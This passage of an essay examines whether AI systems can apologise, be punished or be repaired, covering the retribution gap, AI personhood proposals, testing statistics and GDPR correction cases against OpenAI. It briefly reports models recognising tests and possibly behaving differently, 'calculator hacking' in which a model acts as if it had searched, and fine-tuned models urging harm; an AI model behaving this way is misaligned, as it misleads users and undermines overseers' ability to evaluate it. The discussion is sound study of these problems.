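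Alice may well feel angry. If she then realises that nobody treated her with disregard, her resentment loses its basis. Letting go of it is closer to accepting an excuse than to forgiving, because she no longer thinks anyone wronged her.

The chatbot does better at acknowledgement, at least in what it can write. Ashktorab and colleagues summarise the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology. A chatbot can produce text addressed to the victim that has several of them, such as an accurate account of what happened and a statement of the principle involved. It is much less clear that it has the standing to accept blame, or that it has sincere intentions or feels sorrow and guilt. Ashktorab and colleagues avoid this dispute by allowing that such outputs may strictly be only "quasi-apologies".

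The commitment to change fails because the promise exists only in the text of the first conversation, and the model's weights stay the same afterward. Some products save notes between conversations, which might help Alice but not the next user. Repeating an error doesn't by itself prove that an apology was insincere, since people often relapse. But a person who relapses did intend to change. Even if the chatbot had some sort of intention during the first conversation, nothing carried it over to the second.

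People can still take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward AI systems. Developers already manage and train models, and users can avoid them for tasks they do badly. Strawson thought that treating everyone this way all the time would isolate us from each other, but there is little reason to worry about treating a booking program or a chatbot this way. The objective attitude also doesn't require anyone to find a faulty line of code. So there may still be plenty that people can do about a system that is impossible to forgive and hard to repair.

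### Forgiving the makers

The people who build and run these systems can do wrong, apologise and change. But they can be forgiven only for what they did, and it was Copilot, not anyone at Microsoft, that falsely called Bernklau a child molester. He could forgive anyone at Microsoft who released Copilot without reasonable precautions or ignored his complaint. If they took every reasonable precaution, they have an excuse and he has nothing to forgive them for, however bad the output was.

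An apology from the makers would therefore have to be about their own conduct. Microsoft's public statement admitted no wrongdoing, so it gave Bernklau nothing to accept. The Ars Technica reporter's apology to Shambaugh is an easier case, because publishing the false quotations was the reporter's own act.

Christine Lemmer-Webber, a software developer who works on social networks, is impatient with people who blame ChatGPT for errors in statements they pass on. In a thread on accountability, she argues that being unable to question a system about its errors does not excuse users who spread them. Those users become responsible for the errors, and if they keep spreading them, others will reasonably stop trusting them. This is fair to someone who publishes unchecked AI text, but less fair to a patient or customer who had no way to check it.

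### The desire for someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher argues that even good compensation schemes will leave people dissatisfied. When something harms them, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment. They will do the same when robots cause harm, which will happen more as robots take on more activities. But robots lack the mental capacities that deserved punishment requires, and their makers will often have neither intended nor foreseen the harm. This creates a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but there is no suitable person to punish.

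Danaher supports the psychological part of the argument with experiments in which people pay to punish those who break a group's norms, and with Carlsmith and Darley's finding that people who claim to favour deterrence often still choose punishments according to what the offender deserves. A company may not be a satisfying target for punishment either. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks.

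The weaker part of Danaher's argument is the claim that makers are usually unsuitable targets for blame. He holds that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and that ordinary carelessness isn't enough. He considers whether building any highly autonomous machine might count as reckless, and rejects this as unfair when the designers couldn't reasonably have expected the machine's behaviour. That seems right, but a company that knows its chatbot is accusing a particular man of crimes, and leaves it running unchanged, looks reckless about that accusation. Danaher allows that blaming makers is sometimes appropriate, so the disagreement is about how often the gap will occur.

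The roboticist Thomas Hellström proposes closing the gap by making senior managers answer for the robots they release, as military commanders answer for their troops. Everyone would know this in advance, which would encourage caution and make it fairer to hold managers responsible. The proposal fits less well with retributive punishment, since a manager who took every precaution still wouldn't deserve to suffer for the result.

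People might also satisfy the desire by punishing the machine. Danaher's example is Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher thinks we would be tricking ourselves if we relied on this. He also worries that manufacturers might try to escape blame by designing robots to attract it.

### What experiments find

Some research suggests that such a design could work. Danaher describes a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. In an earlier study by Hinds and colleagues, people attributed less responsibility to robots that looked less human. A robot's appearance shouldn't affect whether it deserves blame, so these findings are a reason not to rely on the public's first reaction.

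*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises a study that compared blame for five kinds of agent, including an "advanced robot", an AI in a human body and a human with poor self-control. The robot received less blame than the other two, but its score was close to the middle of the scale. Another study it summarises found that people place AI at the edge of the group of beings whose welfare matters morally, further out than apple trees and murderers. People are apparently willing to blame AI systems while caring very little about what happens to them.

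These studies mostly ask people for their opinions. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) instead let participants give up some of their own pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. Participants punished equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human, although they judged responsibility differently. So ratings of responsibility may be a poor guide to how people punish. The experiment didn't test how people would punish an AI acting alone.

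Ashktorab and colleagues tested apologies by showing 162 online participants Alice's conversations with a chatbot that had made one of three errors: a wrong reservation time, the invented reference, or a suggestion that she go into nursing or teaching, which she suspected it would not have made to a boy. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose one. A *rote* apology simply said sorry, an *empathic* one focused on the harm to Alice, and an *explanatory* one described how the error happened. The same correction followed each apology. Each participant compared all three pairs of apologies for each error, making nine comparisons, plus one to check that they were paying attention.

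Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented reference. The general preference is a little worrying because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. In the career example, the chatbot attributes its suggestion to stereotypes in its training data, which is plausible but not based on examining any model. Real chatbots can produce equally convincing explanations that are wrong.

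The study did not include apologies from humans, so it can't show whether people forgive machines more easily than they forgive humans. Every correction also succeeded, and Alice was always satisfied at the end. A harder test would show participants the same error again after the apology, as can happen to users of these systems.

### Software that can explain itself

In 2015, Lemmer-Webber met Gerald Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT. She reconstructed their conversation from memory in *A conversation with Sussman on AI and asynchronous programming*. Sussman was uninterested in black-box AI and wanted "software that's accountable", meaning software that could report why it did something, what it expected to happen and what happened instead. He said that if an AI-driven car left the road, he could sue the developer but would much rather take the AI to court.

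The remark about the court was partly a joke, but Sussman had a concrete design in mind. In his *propagator* model, a program consists of cells that pass values to each other, and each value carries a record of where it came from. Lemmer-Webber's example is a program that combines several ways of measuring a building's height. It narrows an object's fall time from the roof to between 3.0255 and 3.0322, and labels this result with the two sources it depends on. If one source turned out to be wrong, a user would know which results to distrust.

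Someone in the group asked how such a system could avoid being a black box. Sussman replied that the brain is one too, but people can still explain their reasoning to each other. Lemmer-Webber compares this to a child who breaks a vase. If the child explains that she was swinging at a fly because she knew you were afraid of insects, it is easier to forgive her, and the two of you can work out how she can avoid breaking another vase next time.

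A language model can produce an explanation like the child's, but without the propagator's record. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025) note that models sometimes make up plausible but absurd explanations for their errors. People also rationalise, so the difference is one of degree. But Sussman's standard is useful because it requires an explanation that others can check against what the system did.

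### Are computers easier to hold accountable?

A page from an IBM training manual states that "a computer can never be held accountable", and people often share it in arguments about AI. According to the blogger Thingelstad (2025), the programmer Simon Willison traced the page to 1979. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, Andy Masley calls the sentiment silly. He thinks it means only that nobody can socially punish a computer, and that punishment is a clumsy way of getting better behaviour. People can watch everything a computer does, rewire it, or replace it for being half a second slow, though it would be totalitarian to treat humans this way.

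Masley's main example is a Waymo self-driving taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymos do over the same distance, and many drive off before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo is covered in cameras and branding, and bad publicity gives the company a strong reason to improve its cars.

Masley is right that punishment isn't the only way to improve behaviour, and a victim may care more about preventing the next accident than about making anyone suffer. But much of his argument is about companies like Waymo, where people can complain and managers worry about losing business. Those pressures wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, whose attacker had no brand name and an anonymous operator. Masley also defines accountability by its results, which leaves out the duty to explain, something Bovens and Sussman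 both wanted.

Some of Masley's comparisons also assume too much about repairs. He imagines a surgeon who finds the fault in the brain of an employee called Martha, rewires it and sends her back to work. According to the uncorrectability claim, no one can do this to a language model, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute. His examples of monitoring and replacement don't have this problem, because a company can compare two models on thousands of questions and deploy the better one without knowing why the other failed.

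Schneier and Sanders explain why human institutions can't simply take over this monitoring. A person who fails at calculus will probably make several related mistakes, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing. Society has built its safeguards around such patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Language models, they wrote in January 2025, make errors scattered across unrelated subjects and sound just as confident when they are wrong. Errors have since become rarer, so their example of a model that might claim that cabbages eat goats is dated. The scatter still matters, because finding one error may not help much in finding the next. However, people can ask a model the same question in ten different ways without wearing it out, and disagreement among the answers can expose an error.

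### Punishing the AI system itself

Sussman's joke about taking the AI to court has become a serious proposal. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide as it likes. An AI agent could have a duty to pay for damage without the right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. The paper focuses mainly on agents with no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

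Leibo and colleagues cite maritime law as a precedent. A court can arrest a ship in harbour and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or revoke its permission to operate. Leibo and colleagues list four purposes of such sanctions: to deter other agents, to satisfy people's desire for retribution, to remove a faulty system, and to reform it.

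Removal and reform don't require treating an AI system as a person. A platform can suspend an agent's account, and reforming a system is just another attempt to repair it. A model with fixed weights won't learn from a fine, but a penalty might deter an agent that plans ahead and has information about it. Experiments would have to test whether this works reliably. Danaher's objection applies to retribution, since the public might feel satisfied although nobody who deserved punishment had received it.

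Arresting a ship also works because ships are expensive and hard to copy. A sanctioned agent could clone itself and return with new credentials, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest permanent identities, deposits that agents would lose for bad behaviour, and checks by the companies that supply the underlying models. These checks would catch agents that rely on commercial models, but would be much harder to enforce against someone running an open model at home, which OpenClaw allows.

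The more basic objection is that sanctions on machines could hide the people behind them. Thingelstad wonders whether making AI appear accountable is a way of avoiding accountability. Even Lemmer-Webber, who likes Sussman's joke, warns that someone might misread it as excusing companies.

As part of their proposal, Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that also capped the owner's liability. Suppose an agent has a deposit of £10,000 and causes £100,000 of damage. If the deposit also capped the owner's liability, the victims would lose £90,000 while the owner kept any earlier profits. Holding the agent formally responsible would then protect the owner, who is best placed to prevent the harm.

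Leibo and colleagues reply that requiring every agent to have a responsible owner isn't enough, because some owners will die, disappear or hide. This is a good reason to have a fund or a power of seizure for ownerless agents, but not to limit what victims can claim when the owner can be found. A law could let victims draw on the agent's deposit immediately and still pursue its owner for the rest.

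## Why a trained model has no line of code to repair

Seizing an AI agent's deposit can compensate its victims, but it leaves the model as it was. To prevent the next error, someone has to correct the model, and the uncorrectability claim denies that anyone can. It combines three claims:

- *Location*: nobody can find the part of the model that produced the error.
- *Confinement*: nobody can change the model to remove the error without changing other things too.
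- *Confirmation*: nobody can show that the error is gone.

Each of these could be true without the others. Doctors cured scurvy with citrus fruit long before anyone knew about vitamin C, so people can sometimes fix a problem without locating its cause. The statement in American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) that "technology that is not understood cannot be repaired" is therefore too strong. A developer could also repair a fault without affecting anything else and have no way to confirm it.

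Eerke Boiten argues for all three in *Does current AI represent a dead end*. Boiten is a professor of cyber security who spent his first 20 years of research on mathematical methods for showing that programs do what they should. He concludes that professional responsibility rules out current AI systems in any serious application.

### No faulty part to find

Engineers understand a large program by understanding its parts. In the restaurant's booking program, for example, a programmer can test the time-zone conversion on its own, and colleagues can use it without reading its code. Boiten calls this property *compositionality* and argues that large neural networks lack it because they have "no internal structure that relates meaningfully to their functionality", and the whole system takes part in every computation.

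To produce one token, a language model's software turns the text so far into lists of numbers. It multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers to the next layer, which does the same with other weights. The last layer gives a score to every token that could come next. In a model with 70 billion weights, this takes roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, or 14 trillion for an answer of 200 tokens. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, but that can still mean billions. The weights behind a false sentence about Martin Bernklau also help to produce recipes and translations for other users. An engineer who printed them out would see a long list of numbers, with no labels linking any of them to a subject such as court reporters.

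Nobody chose the model's weights individually. Bergstrom and West write in *Hard to understand, harder to fix* that the learning algorithm writes the program. An engineer might therefore look for the fault in the training text instead, but this is also difficult. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take one person some 85,000 years to read without a break. The weights also result from an enormous number of small training steps, so removing any single document usually would not have prevented the error. But if a model outputs a private telephone number that appeared on only one web page, that page is almost certainly the source.

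A model can even make errors by connecting things that its training documents rarely mention together. Philip Resnik's *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae. Few texts mention both, but "outnumbered" often appears near each of them, since both involve a small force facing a much larger one. A model can learn from this that the two are related, and it builds further connections on such links. This is a large part of why language models are useful, but it also means that a false association may depend on thousands of texts that are individually accurate.

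Resnik goes further and argues that, for bias at least, "there is no bug to be fixed here." He compares the statements that a nurse is a healthcare worker, that a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, and that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means, while the other two only happen to be true in present-day America. In many contexts it would be wrong to rely on the last one, for example by assuming that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three help a model predict text. According to Resnik, the model has no basis for telling them apart, so when it reproduces a stereotype, it is doing what its developers trained it to do.

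This is a good account of what pre-training rewards, but it doesn't establish what models learn. People also write a lot about which assumptions are unfair, and a model that predicts this writing well might learn the distinction. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to encode it, but he rejects the easiest test, asking the model. Hofmann and colleagues found that models that described African Americans positively when asked directly still showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American dialect.

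Resnik's argument extends fairly naturally to false statements, because the score in pre-training doesn't separately reward truth either. He cites a formal proof by Bouyamourn that, under plausible assumptions, language models must hallucinate. But the proof doesn't establish how often they will do so, and most of the disagreement about using these systems concerns that rate.

### A change that spreads

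If many answers depend on the same weights, changing the weights to correct one answer can alter others. A toy model with two weights, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, shows how. It answers three questions:

- question 1 with *a* + *b*, which gives 5
- question 2 with *a* − *b*, which gives 1
- question 3 with 2*a*, which gives 6.

Suppose the right answer to question 1 is 6 and the other answers are already correct. Raising *a* to 4 fixes question 1 but changes the answer to question 2 from 1 to 2. Raising both weights by 0.5 instead fixes question 1 and leaves question 2 correct, but it changes the answer to question 3 from 6 to 7. A developer who doesn't check question 3 will think the repair worked.

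With only two weights, no change can fix the answer to question 1 and keep both of the other answers. A real model has billions of weights, which leaves much more room for a change that preserves every answer on a developer's list, but people can ask far more questions than anyone can list. Confining a fix to one error may therefore be possible in principle, and how well it works in practice depends on whether developers edit chosen weights or retrain the model more broadly.

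Training on human ratings, the usual way to make a model less offensive, involves a deliberate compromise over this. Resnik points out that developers do not simply maximise the ratings. In simplified form, they maximise

average rating − β × (distance from the original model),

where β determines how heavily they penalise changes. Without the penalty, the model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. With a large penalty, it keeps more of what it learned in pre-training, including the biases. Resnik compares the process to squeezing a balloon, because pushing a problem out of one part makes it appear in another.

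His most striking evidence is an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to write malicious Python code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one model suggested hiring a hitman.

The experiment shows that the effects of training can spread widely. It doesn't show that they always do, or that a small factual correction would have similar effects, since Betley and colleagues were teaching the models to do harm. This spread could also help developers. If training on a few hundred corrected answers about court reporters made a model more careful about everyone who works in a court, that would be better than a repair that only changed its answers about court reporters.

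Developers can do *regression testing* on a model, which means repeating old tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. They can put the same 50,000 questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers, so Boiten's claim that they can't do regression testing is wrong if taken literally. But it is harder to choose the tests than with a conventional program, where developers often know which functions a change could affect and can concentrate on those. A change to a model's weights could affect any answer, so developers have much less idea where to look and rely heavily on broad testing to find out whether a fix has changed anything else.

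### What a clean test record allows

Boiten argues that testing a whole AI system "can never represent more than a drop in the ocean". There are too many possible inputs to try them all. Developers also can't test the parts separately and then rely on them.

We can calculate how much a limited number of tests does establish. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The probability that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is usually taken to be the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

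(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no serious complications and concluded that their techniques were safe. In the published series of keyhole operations that he checked, no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000, or even 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

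For a chatbot that people use ten million times a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

So 10,000 clean tests still allow for up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests, the equivalent of three full days of use. The true rate could be much lower than these upper limits, or even zero, but the tests support only the limits, so they can't establish that an error is gone.

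The tests also have to be independent. Asking a model 100 questions 100 times each gives 10,000 results but covers only 100 questions. Asking each question only once can miss failures, because a model can pass a question once and fail it later. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that one to three attempts per prompt can substantially underestimate how often a model gives harmful responses. Making the sampling less random didn't solve this. In the paper's first experiment, about 92.4 percent of responses were acceptable at the most random setting, and only 94.6 percent were at the least random.

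### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble what users will do. If nobody tests questions about local journalists, a million clean results on other topics are little evidence that the model won't make another error like the one about Martin Bernklau.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave a model records of GPT-5.2's behaviour and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The model classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Tests that are easy to recognise can still be informative, but a model may behave differently when it recognises one, which would make the result weaker evidence about ordinary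 use.

Williams and colleagues propose testing on real conversations instead. They take anonymised conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as a forecast. For some categories of misbehaviour, they could compare this method with OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. When the frequency in one of those categories later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method had predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts.

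The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, mainly because many rates had hardly changed. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. At ten million uses a day, that would mean 3,520 cases a day instead of the predicted 170. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce. They acknowledge that rare failures will remain difficult to predict. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

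There are ways to get more out of each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability *p* that each test question produces the bad behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did so once. A question with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will probably pass a single test, but it is much more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion. They convert each probability into a score,

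ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst question will be in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

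A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than no information about failures that haven't happened yet. The method requires the test questions to come from the same distribution as the real ones. It improves the estimate of the risk but doesn't show that the risk is gone.

By the rule of three, showing that a model is right 99.999 percent of the time takes about 300,000 tests without an error. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a more targeted method that learns which inputs tend to cause failures and samples more of those, which reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. It also found that models with almost the same accuracy on standard tests could have quite different failure rates. However, the experiments used school mathematics problems built from templates, where the full range of questions is easy to define, and no such template exists for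 everything a person might ask a chatbot about a stranger.

### Ordinary programs are hard to check too

Some writers say that a trained model isn't software, just as a photo isn't software merely because a computer stores it. Critics reply that a computer still runs code to turn the weights into an answer, and that a lot of ordinary software is also opaque, partly random or badly tested. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, describe frequent worry online that AI is so different from other systems that software engineering has become obsolete, and they advise readers in their subtitle to "chill". For this section, it matters which of the three claims would also be true of conventional programs.

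It is hard to confirm that either a conventional program or a trained model works correctly. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram studies Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a small table of rules. Among the roughly four billion machines with four internal states, he found more than nine million that correctly add 1 to any number. He also found one that gives the right answer for every number up to 62 but gives 72 for 63. Anyone who tested it on the first 50 numbers would have been confident that it worked. If a program this small can contain an error that tests miss, large conventional programs certainly can.

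Conventional programmers can also prove that a program is correct. Wolfram does this for some of his simplest machines, with short proofs that cover every possible input. He argues that proof won't work for every program, because many are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them. Proofs about such programs get longer as they cover more steps. He thinks neural networks have the same basic problem. His view that irreducibility is common, even among very simple programs, rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a broad conjecture. But Boiten accepts part of the point when he says that software engineering has also struggled with properties such as security, which depend on a whole system.

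A proof that a program is correct needs an exact specification of what the program should do, such as "adds 1 to every number". An exact specification for "never says anything false about a living person" is much harder to write, because it would have to include the facts about every living person. A proof about a language model would probably have to cover a narrower property.

The comparison is much weaker evidence against the location claim. Wolfram can explain why some of his machines fail. One goes wrong at 7 because the part that reads the tape makes a few extra movements whenever the number ends in three 1s in binary, and writes incorrect digits. He found this by watching the machine run step by step. His company's quality assurance team has dealt with more than half a million bugs over four decades, and he says the vast majority are now fixed. An engineer can also watch every multiplication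 in a language model, but will learn little from this without a way to tell what the numbers represent.

Conventional software only partly confines the effects of a change. Changes to one part of a large program often break another, which is why regression testing exists. But designers can limit how the parts affect each other, and they have had decades to get better at it.

### Horizon, a system that people could have fixed

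A different objection comes from the UK Post Office's Horizon system, a conventional accounting program that Fujitsu built and the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Its bugs could make money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office demanded the money from the people who ran the branches and prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. Fujitsu staff knew about some of the bugs, while the Post Office insisted for years that the system was robust. In 2019, a High Court judge examined the alleged bugs one by one and found that Horizon had been capable of causing such shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

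Horizon counts against the conclusion people draw from the location, confinement and confirmation claims, that we should prefer software we can repair wherever errors matter. It doesn't refute the claims themselves, because they are about trained models and Horizon had faulty lines of code that engineers could find and change. Being able to repair Horizon did little for the people it harmed while the Post Office refused to accept that anything was wrong. Those people had limited access to the system's records, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. An opaque system whose operator investigates complaints and compensates people for mistakes might have done them less harm.

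A supporter of the uncorrectability claim could reasonably reply that specific bugs eventually helped the branch operators win in court, but someone accused on the basis of a language model's output might never be able to point to one. They could show that the model makes similar errors when asked similar questions. That would be useful evidence, but weaker than showing exactly how the error in their own case came about.

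### Which limits would outlast present models

The arithmetic of testing will apply to any future model, as it does to surgery. A better model may fail less often, but 10,000 tests without a failure will still give the same upper limit on its failure rate unless developers have other evidence, such as a proof or a good understanding of how the model works inside. This is also the least damaging part of the confirmation claim, because nobody demands certainty from surgeons. Boiten accepts current AI for weather forecasting, where people have always expected probabilities, and in limited roles where other parts of a system can reliably detect its errors. His argument is much stronger against a system that needs to be right every time than against one that needs to be right 99.9 percent of the time.

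The location claim depends more on how developers currently build models and how well researchers can interpret them. Boiten calls the problem foundational, by which he means foundational to today's large neural networks. He hopes for networks made of meaningful parts, and thinks hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit models of knowledge should be possible. Resnik says his conclusion could change if his assumptions did: one general-purpose model, a huge and unsystematic collection of human text, and no evidence from outside text. Some models already learn from images as well as text, which weakens the last assumption, though images can carry stereotypes too.

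Confinement is harder to classify. When a model stores what it has learned in shared weights, a change meant for one subject may affect others, but sharing also lets the model connect *Les Misérables* with Thermopylae. A model with completely separate parts for every subject would be easier to repair but would probably be worse at making such connections. How much worse is an empirical question, and neither Boiten nor Resnik estimates it.

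## Correcting false statements about a person

It is hard to change what a model outputs on one subject without affecting others, but the law may require a correction when the subject is a living person. EU law has required personal data to be accurate since 1995. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right to *rectification*, which lets them demand that a company correct false personal data about them. Correcting a database is easy because a clerk can find the record with the wrong birthday and type in the right one.

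Two other GDPR rules support this right. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 15 lets people ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from. Without that information, someone may be unable to tell whether a false statement came from an inaccurate website or from the model itself.

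### The noyb complaints

Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, and could not block it without blocking everything else about him. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent another reply to his request for his data in June 2024, but the reply still seemed incomplete. The Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement, then decided that it did not have sole responsibility for the case. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator in January 2025 and was still pending that December.

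The second complaint was about a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and that the age gap it invented between them was close to the real one. These details would have made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him. Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply.

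By the time noyb filed the complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) explains that the group filed anyway because the false data might still be in the model, and argues that the GDPR covers data a company uses internally as well as data it shows to others. noyb also says that, on current knowledge, Holmen could be sure the falsehood was gone only if OpenAI retrained the entire model. In the complaint, the group asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to be accurate about Holmen, rather than retrain it, and suggests a fine.

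noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly did sales and had no real say over the model. This did not work. By June 2025 the Irish regulator was in charge, and noyb's log still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after the complaint.

### What happens to a correction request

The most detailed account of how OpenAI handles these requests is *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, published in May 2026 by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated the company with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The findings concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, though the regulators also considered what the company had changed for later models.

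OpenAI described the following procedure:

1. The person sends a request with links to the chats and enough detail to show that the statement is false.
2. OpenAI verifies that the information relates to that person, for example through an email address or telephone number.
3. It checks whether the model produces the statement.
4. It assesses the case individually, considering among other things whether the person is a public figure.
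5. If the statement is false, it may try to fine-tune the model. If it cannot correct the error that way, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist.

The blocklist uses two filters, one on what users type and one on what the model writes. If either finds a listed name, ChatGPT doesn't answer the question or doesn't show that part of the answer. OpenAI's answer to Schrems was too simple, since the company told the Canadian regulators that it may at least attempt a correction.

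A request can fail well before the last step. Holmen could easily prove that his sons were alive, but it is much harder for a person to prove that nobody has ever accused them of harassment. At the third step, OpenAI could easily miss a rare error, though the link to the original chat should help.

OpenAI said that "reverse-training" a model to remove someone's information is not currently feasible. Each adjustment to the weights during training depends on all the earlier ones, so OpenAI cannot isolate the influence of any one document. It also keeps no record of which documents changed which weights. When someone wants their data deleted, OpenAI therefore leaves the existing model unchanged, but blocks the person's details in ChatGPT's answers and removes them from the text it uses to train future models.

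This is a good explanation of why OpenAI can't run the training backwards, but it doesn't rule out removing the information by changing the weights in some other way, which unlearning researchers try to do. The regulators recommended in their preliminary report that OpenAI either "untrain" its models or demonstrate why it couldn't. OpenAI's final commitments don't include untraining.

Even finding a person in the training data is difficult. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI explained that it had no index of people and could search only for specific identifiers. It found no trace of the person's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. But a failed search for an email address is weak evidence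 of whether the training data includes articles that mention the person by name. The person told OpenAI they were still dissatisfied, and the company sent a further explanation. When the person didn't answer the regulator's last letter, the regulator treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn, almost two years after the original request.

### People who cannot prove who they are

OpenAI corrects or blocks information only if it can verify that the information is about the person asking. Someone with a common name may learn only whether that name appears in the training data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts asked how many requests pass this test, but OpenAI gave no evidence of the proportion.

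Without such a check, people could get true information about a rival removed or obtain a stranger's data. Blocking a common name would also affect everyone else who has it. But a false statement can identify someone without containing anything OpenAI would accept as proof. Suppose ChatGPT says Anna Berg, a nurse in a small town, stole from her patients. Her neighbours would know who that was, but OpenAI might not be able to tell which of the hundreds of women with that name it was about.

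The federal regulator accepted part of this gap, reasoning that if OpenAI can't link a piece of training data to a particular individual, it may not be that individual's personal information, so withholding it does limited harm. That is reasonable for a name somewhere in a vast collection of text, but it would be a poor reason to leave a false answer about Anna Berg uncorrected, because readers can connect the answer to her even if OpenAI can't.

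Public figures can usually prove their identity, but OpenAI may refuse to remove information about them if it thinks the public has an interest in the information. It generally counts people as public figures if they have a Wikipedia page or a similar presence online. The regulators didn't get enough evidence to judge whether this process works well.

### What the Canadian regulators found

All four regulators found that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to give people adequate ways to access, correct and delete their data. Three also found a breach of accuracy rules, though British Columbia's finding covered only some uses of the data. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy because its rule applies only when an organisation uses the data to make a decision about someone.

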